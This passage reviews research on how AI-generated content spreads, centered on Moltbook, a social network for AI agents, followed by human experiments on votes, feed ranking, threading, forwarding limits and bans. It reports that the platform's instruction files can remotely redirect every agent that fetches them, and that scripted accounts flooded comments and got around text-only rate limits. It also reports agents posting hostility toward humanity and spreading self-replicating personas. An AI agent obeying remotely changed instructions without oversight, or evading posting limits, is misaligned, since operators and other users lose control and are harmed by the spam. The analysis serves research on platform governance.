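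Paying creators increases the volume of AI content. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) describes creators who earn advertising money from AI videos, including the maker of a YouTube channel about an adventurous kitten. PPC Land reports that a network of more than 200 websites produced AI articles for as little as $2.25 each. At that price, a creator can profit from posts that few people see, so a platform might reduce the volume by changing whom it pays, without changing its ranking.

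Audience taste is hard to separate from ranking, because most feeds are ranked using data on what people watch. If viewers like videos of kittens in peril, a feed trained on viewing time will show more of them, and AI is a cheap way to make them. The ranking then spreads AI content, but it would also spread the work of a human animator who could make the videos as fast. Demoting everything made with AI would penalize harmless uses without changing viewers' preference for these videos.

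Outside researchers could learn something about how a platform affects the reach of AI-generated posts by running the same detector on a random sample of everything posted and a random sample of what users see. If AI made up 40 percent of posts but 20 percent of views, something between posting and viewing would be reducing its reach. The July figures for LinkedIn show a similar gap, with Originality.ai flagging 81 percent of sampled posts and GPTZero flagging 42 percent of posts seen, but the detectors and the kinds of posts differed too much for the comparison to mean much. Even a well-matched comparison would combine the effects of ranking with those of users' choices about whom to follow. Separating them requires an experiment that changes the order of the feed but keeps the available posts the same.

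## Observations of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are supposed only to watch. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta later bought it. Its design closely follows Reddit's, so researchers can check whether threads, votes and communities work among agents as they do among people. Agents rarely replied to replies or voted on comments. The largest patterns on the site seem to have come from people or from the platform's instruction files for agents.

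### How agents use the site

Agents post in topic communities called submolts. Other agents can vote a post up or down, comment on it, or reply to a comment. Votes determine the post's score, which the feed can use to rank it. They also earn the author points called karma. Every new agent joins five default submolts, including one named "general."

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents come to use Moltbook. The owner of an OpenClaw agent installs skill.md, a text file that lists what the agent can do on Moltbook. Following an instruction in that file, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Each time it wakes, it downloads a second file, heartbeat.md, and follows the steps in it, checking the feed and deciding whether to comment or post. A third file, rules.md, sets limits. Moltbook keeps these files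 on its own server, so it can edit one to change the instructions of every agent that fetches it.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook from its opening to October 6 and collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Most of these agents soon became inactive. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later dropped by more than 90 percent. By October, agents still published about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

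### Who started the themes that spread

In Moltbook's first days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity drew worldwide attention. Public posts don't reveal whether an agent wrote them unprompted or because its owner told it to. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) still treats this uncertainty as a main limit on what researchers can learn from the site.

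Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found Moltbook's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found instead that nearly every X account linked to an agent controlled exactly one, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71 percent of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could easily have opened many of them.

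Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

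Li applied this method to 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Only 9,838 accounts had the required five posts. Li classified 15.3 percent of these accounts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and the rest as somewhere in between. The timing classes were almost unrelated to promotional language in the posts or to features of the owners' X accounts, so Li relied on a natural experiment to test them.

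On February 1, the security hole forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. The site reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it came back. Li expected agents with an attentive human operator to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

This result supports the method less than it seems to. The 36.9 percent doesn't match the 54.8 percent that Li reports elsewhere, and the larger figure would shrink the difference. Li also found that regular accounts rose from 9.2 percent of active accounts just before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart. Li attributes this rise to autonomous agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the premise of the test.

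Irregular timing can also have causes other than a human prompt. An agent that posted exactly every four hours throughout the two weeks, except during the outage, would have a CoV of 1.02, just inside the human-influenced class, unless the calculation excluded the outage. On February 5, Moltbook also shortened the interval between check-ins from four hours to 30 minutes, so an agent that followed both schedules could look erratic over the whole period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. Many of these accounts acted several times a minute, which suggests a script rather than a person typing. The researchers counted comments as well as posts, so their measure differs from Li's, but the 54.8 percent probably includes many automated accounts.

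Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. Talk of consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. Hostility to humanity began with an account in the middle range. Li couldn't classify the first accounts to mention secret languages or to use the phrase "my human." So no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But four accounts drawn at random from all those Li classified would have had a 51 percent chance of including no autonomous ones, and a 39 percent chance of including at least three irregular ones.

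All six themes also became less common after the shutdown. Hostile posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of all posts, and posts about consciousness from 10.2 to 4.0 percent. Li takes this as a sign that people had been sustaining the themes, but a theme's share can also fall because its novelty wears off or because other kinds of posts multiply. The first account to raise a theme is also not necessarily the source of later posts, since many agents could have started discussing consciousness independently, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' laboratory agents did.

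The phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2 percent of posts before the shutdown, has a clearer origin. The platform's skill.md file had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, so the platform probably seeded the phrase simultaneously in every agent that read the file.

A few prolific accounts can also make a pattern look common. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) examined posts from April and May that made claims about agents as a group, such as that agents share a threat or deserve rights. Posts about laws and court rulings seemed especially likely to contain such claims. But only 26 of the 227 authors in the sample made them, and five of those authors wrote 62 percent of the total. One author wrote 46 percent of the claims about legal matters. The exact numbers are uncertain, because an AI model labeled the posts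 and a second model that checked a sample agreed with only 38 percent of the positive labels. Still, a count of posts would have suggested that many agents had taken up the idea.

### The token-minting routine

The most common pattern on Moltbook was a short line of code naming a token and an amount. When an agent posted one, a separate website read the post and credited the agent with that many tokens. Outside developers had adapted the format, called MBC-20, from a Bitcoin standard for use on the site.

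Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted 2.19 million posts over 61 days and found that 62.8 percent were token transactions. Nearly two thirds of posting agents posted nothing else. On February 9, the peak day, token transactions made up 356,484 of 371,221 posts.

People designed this routine, so it isn't strictly an AI-originated pattern, but it shows how a routine can spread among agents without persuading any of them. An agent's owner could earn tokens even if nobody read the post, so demoting these posts in the feed would have done little to discourage them. A platform would have had to refuse the posts or make the tokens harder to earn.

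Some agents objected to the flood of token posts. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts about the flood in communities unrelated to tokens, 305 of them complaints. One described a feed that was 90 percent code. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing a norm, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents did so. The complaints were scarce, about one for every 2,000 token posts in the data, and there is no sign that they reduced the flood.

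### Threads

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 519,297 discussions that had at least one comment. In 85.6 percent of them, all the comments replied directly to the original post. Only 0.5 percent went three levels deep. In 91.4 percent of the discussions, the post's author never commented.

When one agent on Moltbook commented on another's posts, the other commented back in only 3.3 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and likewise finds mostly one-way broadcasts on Moltbook and more back-and-forth on Reddit.

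Ayan objects that earlier researchers mixed conversation with token transactions. Only 8.2 percent of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3 percent of other posts, so Moltbook looks much less silent without them. Ayan also says that threads look less shallow when token posts are removed, but the published figures show that any difference is small. Across all posts, 93.4 percent of comments were direct replies to the post, and 83.7 percent of comments were on non-token posts. Even if every reply to a comment came from non-token posts, at least 92 percent of the comments on those posts would still be direct replies. Among these posts, agents returned a comment only 2.69 percent of the time.

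Longer discussions branched somewhat. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2 percent of discussions with 25 to 99 comments were completely flat, and their typical maximum depth was three levels. They estimated that a discussion with ten times as many comments was about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

Agents on Moltbook seem to have taken in some of what they answered. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who come close to calling the comments empty, found that a direct reply shared only about 3 percent of its vocabulary with the post, and that a program trained on human debates detected no argumentative link in 64.6 percent of cases. However, a comment can agree with a post or react to it without repeating its words. Ayan compared meanings instead of words and found an average similarity of 0.182 between posts and their actual comments, against 0.117 for random pairs.

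Li tried to measure how long the character of a post lasts down a chain of replies. He estimated a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 in threads started by autonomous accounts. Taken literally, these figures mean that in the human-influenced threads about 30 percent of the original character remains after one reply and 9 percent after two, compared with 38 and 15 percent in the autonomous threads.

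Li, however, fitted the half-lives to word counts. In threads from human-influenced accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the post to 65 in direct replies and 16 at the next level. In threads from autonomous accounts, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. Neither series closely follows its half-life, and only 267 threads were deep enough to include. A 16-word reply can also pass on an entire idea, or a seed's most effective sentence. The half-lives therefore suggest that agents' replies get shorter, but they can't show how quickly a persona or belief fades.

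About 91 percent of the material on Li's six themes appeared in original posts rather than replies. Moltbook's threads exposed a pattern to agents that replied once, but produced few long exchanges in which agents could repeat it to each other, as the owners of Spiral personas did on Reddit.

### Votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 percent of comments on Moltbook had no upvotes, and that only 1,084 of 6.7 million had a downvote. More than half of posts also had no upvotes.

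The votes that agents did cast went to very few accounts. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues measured this in *Let There Be Claws* (2026) with the Gini index, which is 0 when every account has an equal share and 1 when a single account has everything. In the first 12 days, it was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Accounts that arrived early received far more votes, as the urn model of cumulative advantage would predict, but they also had more time to collect them, and Price and colleagues did not correct for this.

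Karma did not closely follow participation. The five accounts with the most karma held a combined 551,000 points but averaged only ten posts each. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that these accounts got their karma from outside ordinary activity. A feed that relied on karma could therefore have given a few accounts a large audience for reasons unrelated to what they wrote.

Agents may have commented so much more than they voted partly because heartbeat.md had no explicit step for upvoting until March, although skill.md recommended it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in discussions of every size. De Marzo and colleagues found that discussions with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two rise in proportion. They ruled out downvotes, the author's standing,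 contentious content and the late arrival of comments as causes, and the pattern has continued for months after the launch.

It is also unclear whether votes changed what agents wrote. Feng and colleagues found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to publish more after their most upvoted post than before it, and that their later posts fit their stated personas less well. Votes may have encouraged the agents, but if posts attracted the most votes during the busy launch, an agent's most upvoted post would come early and most of its posts would follow, even if votes had no effect.

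In Li's data, posts on topics suggested in Moltbook's skill.md averaged 38 upvotes, against about 8 for other posts. Li also found that the posts on suggested topics sounded more natural and contained less advertising, so the suggestions may have improved them. A pattern in a platform's own files can therefore have an advantage both because many agents produce it and because other agents upvote it.

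Voting did little to limit harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, based on examples that people had checked. Ten accounts produced 20.5 percent of the labeled content and received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. If the labels are roughly right, moderators could have removed a fifth of this content by acting on those ten accounts, but they could not have identified the accounts as harmful from the votes.

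### Communities

People who post in a chess forum on Reddit usually want to discuss chess, but agents on Moltbook mostly did not keep to a community's topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted Moltbook's posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5 percent of the 863 communities with at least ten posts covered nearly all of them in similar proportions. The travel community had no posts about travel. Almost 98 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

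One community, general, held 63.4 percent of all posts, and two thirds of those were token transactions. The instruction files also pointed agents there, since every example of how to write a post named general as the destination. Agents could choose among thousands of communities, but many seem to have copied the example.

Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, reached a similar conclusion by trying to predict which new communities each agent would join. They gave nine methods nine weeks of data and tested them on the tenth week. A list of the ten most popular communities that an agent hadn't yet visited predicted 2.3 percent of its later choices. The best method, which used overlaps between communities' members, predicted 2.4 percent. Matching communities to the agent's description of itself predicted only 0.1 percent. Methods designed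 to learn an agent's tastes did worse than the popularity list, even for agents with long histories.

All of these predictions were poor, so they don't prove that agents lack preferences, but they suggest that popularity and structure are more informative than an agent's stated interests. On a site like Moltbook, a ranking that favors popular communities could steer agents toward topics unrelated to their descriptions.

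Communities differed, however. Feng and colleagues found recurring types of post in 130 of 189 larger communities, though token transactions accounted for some of these. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that similar agents tended to join and stay in the same specialized communities. A community may therefore develop a recognizable way of posting even if its name is a poor guide to its topics. These studies covered only public communities, so they don't show what effects private spaces have.

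### New posts and the four busiest commenters

Agents mostly met through new posts. Li classified 67,836 first contacts, each being the first time one agent commented on another's post. In 85.9 percent of them, the post had fewer than ten upvotes at the time. Mentions of an agent's name accounted for 0.8 percent, and posts with at least 100 upvotes for about half a percent. Popular posts were therefore not the main way agents found new partners, despite the extreme concentration of votes. The 85.9 percent figure follows partly from the definition, since most posts have fewer than ten upvotes.

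This made the site easy to flood. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the comments that Li collected, nearly all on February 5. They commented mostly on new posts with few votes, where an early comment is prominent. When several of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a single script was working through a list. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a filter that checked only for repeated text could have missed them.

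The four accounts' share of collected comments fell from 32.1 percent in the first period to 0.5 percent between February 5 and 10. In the abstract, Li attributes the drop to an intervention by the platform, but the results describe no such action. The accounts were already almost inactive before February 5, so their operator may have stopped using them. The one-third share is also uncertain because Li collected only 11.6 percent of the 3.86 million comments from those two weeks. The four accounts' known comments make up 3.4 percent of the 3.86 million.

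Removing the four accounts would not have ended the practice. On the same day, another account posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours. Li also found 174,282 comments with no author's name, which could have come from the platform or from people hiding their accounts.

### Six changes to the agents' instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used changes in Moltbook's files as natural experiments. They found 41 old copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and identified six changes between January 31 and early March. They compared the week before each change with the week after, except for the last change, where they used only the four days after.

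| Date (2026) | Change in the files | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that received a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | On their first day, new agents may make 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
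| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | A math puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About March 1 | A new checklist: answer comments on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

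The researchers conclude that limits and checklist steps change what agents do, while advice has no effect until it becomes a step. Their explanation is that an agent carries out heartbeat.md every time it wakes, but nothing prompts it to follow a recommendation in skill.md at any particular time. A server-enforced limit works even on an agent that ignores the text, because the server can reject extra posts.

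Several habits fit this explanation. Agents rarely upvoted while upvoting was only a recommendation, rarely returned to their own posts while checking for replies was not a listed step, and seldom followed each other while the advice in the files was to be very selective. The six changes are weaker evidence because other things were happening at the same time.

On February 5, the four busiest commenters posted an average of nearly 30,000 comments each, although the comment limit of January 31 should have prevented this. Either the server did not enforce the limit or the commenters found a way around it. Anyone who writes a script can ignore a limit that exists only as text in a file.

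More frequent check-ins were meant to increase activity, and Zerhoudi and colleagues think that posts then multiplied faster than agents could comment on them. The week after the change also included February 9, when 96 percent of posts were token transactions, which seldom get comments. The median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds.

After Moltbook limited new agents' activity, their average number of first-day comments fell from 29 to 0.4. The limits seem to have had the clearest effect, but the cap of 20 comments can't explain most of the drop, since the new average was far below it. New agents also averaged 3.6 posts, more than the rule allowed. A likelier cause is that tens of thousands of token-minting agents arrived the day after the rule changed. These agents posted but rarely commented, so the average would have fallen without any rule.

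The ban on cryptocurrency promotion looks similar. Cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell by 83 percent, but their share of all posts there only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, so other posts must have fallen by about 79 percent. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day, and the rule may have removed 18 percent of those. Their share kept falling, to 15.1 percent in the week before February 25, then rebounded to 53.1 percent. The ban could have worked slowly, or interest in the tokens could have fluctuated.

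The math puzzle may have worked better than the researchers think. They judge it a failure because spam nearly doubled, but their count includes posts still waiting for verification. Verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while those waiting rose from about 3,500 to 21,000. If the site hid posts until their authors solved the puzzle, readers would have seen little of the surge. The advice on following changed at the same time, so it is impossible to say what caused the surge.

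The new checklist introduced in March is the best test of whether a step works where advice had failed, and its results are mixed. It made answering comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. It also explicitly told agents to upvote. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, but the share of posts with one fell slightly. The large effect was on the number of posts, which nearly halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a line telling agents not to post merely because time has passed, which they class as a way of suppressing volume. The line reads more like advice than a step, though it was in the file that agents execute.

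Four days is a short time, and the researchers know the date of the change only approximately. De Marzo and colleagues found that by October the depths of longer discussions clustered around two values, up from one at launch. Some agents may have begun following the checklist's instruction to answer replies, but nobody has tested this. Moltbook could do so by giving a new file to a random half of its agents and comparing them with the rest.

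### Human-like statistics without human-like conversation

De Marzo and colleagues give a more favorable picture of Moltbook than Zerhoudi and colleagues do. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most get little response, as on Reddit. New comments become rarer roughly in proportion to a post's age, as researchers had found on Twitter. This decline held for posts from each month between February and August. To see these patterns, the researchers first removed 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with comments. The removed posts were under 1 percent of all posts but held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

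The two accounts are compatible, because such statistics don't require conversation. If agents respond to whatever is new or already popular, a few posts will become far more popular than the others, which will fade. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows this using records that include what each agent could see. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered a small public wiki that they could edit during a timed test, and used it to help each other pass. The paper models the agents as copying what they saw when they chose pages, names and page layouts. These simple models, each with one adjustable number, reproduced most of the patterns, including the few very crowded pages.

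This kind of copying could be dangerous on a social network. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* warns that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach every agent, because a few accounts receive so much of the engagement. In Goel and colleagues' formula, such extreme inequality in engagement lowers the threshold for R toward zero.

The warning depends on using comments and votes to infer which agents read each other's posts. Li's data suggest that agents mostly respond to new posts with few votes, so the accounts with the most engagement may not be the ones that other agents read most. Agents that lose the posts they have browsed at the end of each session also have little time to pass on ideas from them. Researchers cannot calculate R for Moltbook because, as Li, Han and Zhang point out, there is currently no feasible way to log what an agent there has seen.

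## Experiments on people: votes, feeds, threads, sharing limits and bans

On human platforms, researchers can choose what each user sees and record what the user does next. Nobody has yet done this on Moltbook. The evidence is strongest for votes and ranking, where researchers could randomly assign people or comments to conditions. For threading and bans, they had to compare behavior before and after a platform made a change. These studies mostly measured votes, replies or attitudes, and seldom measured whether one person copied another, so they are better evidence about exposure (k in the branching model) than about the chance of adoption (p).

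### Votes and popularity counts

In the urn model, equally good posts can end up with very different numbers of votes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this kind of effect on people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds," each with its own download counts that started at zero.

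In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than among participants who saw no counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Songs that were popular in that group still rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

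The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a column with the most downloaded song at the top. The column, which is closer to a ranked feed, produced more inequality and more unpredictability. It gave popular songs a better position and also made their popularity more obvious, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A platform that hid its vote counts but still ranked posts by votes might keep much of the inequality and unpredictability.

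False popularity counts can also be self-fulfilling. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' popularity so that the least popular appeared the most popular. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular became unpopular. The very best songs eventually recovered, which is consistent with the ranking model by Analytis and colleagues.

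In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how an early vote on a comment affects later votes on a working news site. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments on the unnamed site, which is similar to Reddit. Each comment automatically received an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see one with no artificial vote (UPI, 2013). If 5 percent of first readers normally upvote a comment, for example, 6.6 percent would do so after an artificial upvote. By the end of the experiment, the artificially upvoted comments had ratings 25 percent higher on average.

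Artificial downvotes also made the first reader more likely to upvote the comment, and these upvotes canceled out the false vote. Someone trying to manipulate such a site would therefore gain more by upvoting their own posts than by downvoting other people's.

These results probably apply to the visibility of AI-originated patterns, since readers who respond to the vote count on a person's comment have little reason to ignore it on a chatbot's. Readers might respond differently if they recognized a comment as AI text, but neither experiment tested that. Voting for a comment is also very different from imitating it. Suppose that a 25 percent higher rating brings 25 percent more readers, which the experiment did not test. With an R of 0.8, a false upvote on the original alone would raise the expected total from five adopters to six. If an operator could also upvote every copy, R would reach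 1 and the expected total would have no limit.

### Repeated exposure

Damon Centola tested complex contagion in 2010 with 1,528 members of an online health community. He gave each participant a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" in either a clustered network, where a participant's buddies were often buddies with each other, or a random network, where they usually were not. When a participant registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email about it, so people in clustered networks were more likely to hear about the forum from several buddies. On average, 54 percent of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and registration spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks.

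This is good evidence that hearing from several contacts can matter even when they are strangers, and it supports the idea that a small Discord server could sustain a pattern that would die out in a large feed. But people risk little ridicule by registering for an anonymous forum. They might need more reinforcement before announcing that their chatbot has awakened, or most might refuse however many others had done it. Centola's participants also could not choose their contacts, whereas people join a Spiral server because the subject already interests them. In later simulations, Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps only under fairly narrow conditions, so we can't tell from one health forum which kinds of networks help AI personas spread.

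### Ranking on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of ranking by reordering posts in the existing X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. For ten days, software used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents, then increased or decreased how many of them each volunteer saw.

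Volunteers who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more felt colder. The change was about two points on a 100-point scale, according to the version published in *Science* in 2025. That is a small effect, but it came from reordering only one kind of post for ten days. The experiment measured people's feelings, so it can't show whether they began to write hostile posts themselves.

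The same method would work well for studying AI-originated patterns. Researchers could use a model to detect Spiral manifestos, rank them lower in the feeds of a random half of volunteers, and count how many people in each half later tried a seed. They would need far more than 1,256 volunteers because so few people try a seed.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey about seven weeks later. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

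Among people who started with the chronological feed, 82.1 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8 percent of those who stayed. Switching also made their views on policy and current events slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, and made them more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7 percent, compared with 8.0 percent). Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

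The researchers think the accounts people follow help explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, users followed some of the activists who wrote them, and they kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people's original feeds, so users who had chosen the chronological feed may simply respond differently to an algorithm from those who had kept the default.

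If the explanation is right, a few weeks of promotion could have a lasting effect on an AI-originated pattern. People who followed a persona's account during that time would keep seeing its posts after the platform stopped recommending them, so k would stay higher than before the promotion. Demoting a persona late would therefore limit the pattern's spread less than never promoting it.

Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, who tested targeted demotion, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties. Gauthier's team switched the whole algorithm on or off, which adds and removes many kinds of posts at once, and the effects of those posts may offset each other. For a platform worried about one pattern, the evidence on targeted demotion is therefore more relevant than the evidence on chronological feeds.

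### Threading on two news sites

The Spanish news site Menéame, which works much like Reddit, replaced its chronological list of comments with a branching tree of replies in January 2015. In *To Thread or Not to Thread*, Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner (2017) analyzed almost 5.4 million comments on 72,005 front-page stories from 2011 to 2015. Replies had always included the number of the comment they answered, so the researchers could also reconstruct the threads from before the change.

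They focused on reciprocity, the share of reply links between users that go both ways. If Ana and Ben reply to each other and Carla replies to Ben without getting an answer, two of the three links are reciprocal. After a correction for links that would be reciprocal by chance, the measure jumped by about 0.02, on a scale where 1 means every link is reciprocal, and then rose faster than before. Reciprocity had already been increasing for years, and the researchers had no comparison site. But the sharpest break in the data, located by a statistical search, fell in the month of the redesign, and they report no other change to the site at that time.

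Comments also drew replies for longer. In the study's model of how threads grow, a comment's novelty is multiplied by a number τ each time someone adds another comment. The redesign raised τ by about 0.08. If τ rose from 0.80 to 0.88, a comment's novelty would halve after about five further comments instead of three. A chatbot's message could keep drawing replies for longer in such a thread, but so could an objection to it. Menéame kept the oldest branches at the top, which made it harder for people to notice a new comment that started a separate argument.

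In late 2012, the Guardian's website introduced a simpler form of threading that placed all replies in a single level under the original comment and showed only the first few unless readers asked for more. Budak, Garrett and colleagues studied 1.25 million comments from five sections of the site in *Threading is Sticky* (2017). Before the change, about 22 percent of new commenters posted again within 30 days. This dropped to 20 percent around the time of the change, when many users were complaining about it, and later rose to 24 percent. The share of comments that were replies, which had been about 38 percent, began to grow by an extra quarter of a percentage point a day.

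But reciprocity fell from about 0.38 to 0.31. Budak and colleagues suggest that the layout encouraged people to seek attention. A reply to an unanswered comment near the top of the page was easy to see, while an answer to someone's reply was often hidden. Two-way exchanges therefore made up a smaller share of the total, even though more people received a reply.

The researchers also had no comparison site, but they point out that the environment section changed about three weeks before the others. Similar effects on different dates would make an outside cause less likely. This check does little to rule out an outside cause for the growth in replies, because the environment section was one of two where that growth was not statistically significant.

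The two threading designs had opposite effects on two-way exchanges. Owners who passed long messages between their Spiral personas on Reddit relied on deep threads, and the Guardian's layout would have made their exchanges harder to follow. But deep threads don't guarantee long exchanges, as Moltbook shows. Neither study examined whether people adopted the ideas or phrases they replied to, so it is still a guess that more replies lead to more copying.

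### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp lowered the number of chats to which a user can forward a message at once from 20 to five to slow the spread of rumors. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) studied this limit with a simulation rather than an experiment on users. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and built their networks from the real membership lists. The largest network, for India, had 362,739 users in 5,839 groups.

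Each simulation began with one user with a message to share. That user could send it to up to five, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being tested. Everyone in those groups was exposed to the message and might then share it too. A limit of five delayed the spread by a factor of up to 100 compared with a limit of 256, but a highly contagious message still reached the whole network.

The finding that limits delay messages without stopping them depends partly on the basic model's assumption that users never lose interest, which means that everyone in a connected network eventually shares the message. The researchers also ran a version in which messages expire. With a limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached almost all of them. Many real messages may not last long enough to spread that far, since about 80 percent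 of the images the researchers tracked disappeared within two days. A delay can therefore prevent a message from spreading widely if people lose interest in it first.

The branching model gives a rough idea of which messages a limit would stop. Suppose each group has 100 members and the groups hardly overlap. A user who forwards a message to 20 groups reaches 2,000 people, so R is above 1 if more than one in 2,000 of them does the same. With a limit of five groups, the user reaches 500 people, and R is above 1 only if more than one in 500 forwards it to five groups. The lower limit would therefore stop messages that between one in 2,000 and one in 500 recipients forward, and only slow those that more people forward.

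This reasoning applies best to AI-generated images and other content that people forward unchanged. A seed is harder to contain, because a user can post a reworded version as a new message. A delay could still help if it gave the developer time to correct the model. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest disabling forwarding for a particular item while many people have seen it but not yet shared it. Such items are hard to trace on WhatsApp, because it is encrypted, and in any other private space that the platform can't read.

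### Bans and displacement

Reddit banned five subreddits for harassment in 2015, and several research teams studied what the subreddits' users did next. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) summarizes this work. Users who stayed on Reddit reduced their hate speech by at least 80 percent, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues. Some users tried to set up replacement subreddits, but these efforts soon failed.

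Reddit's 2015 bans are better evidence for sustained action across a platform than for removing single posts, because Reddit itself closed whole communities and could do the same to their replacements. Lopez describes Spiral users who founded new subreddits after moderators removed their posts, but those moderators were volunteers who could act only within their own subreddits. Her account therefore need not contradict the evidence from the 2015 bans.

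A ban may also push users off the platform. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a community for supporters of Donald Trump, in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a community for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each date. They left out the 15 days on either side of the date, fitted a trend line to each period and measured the gap between the lines. The table shows the gap as a percentage of the daily average before the date.

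| Daily measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

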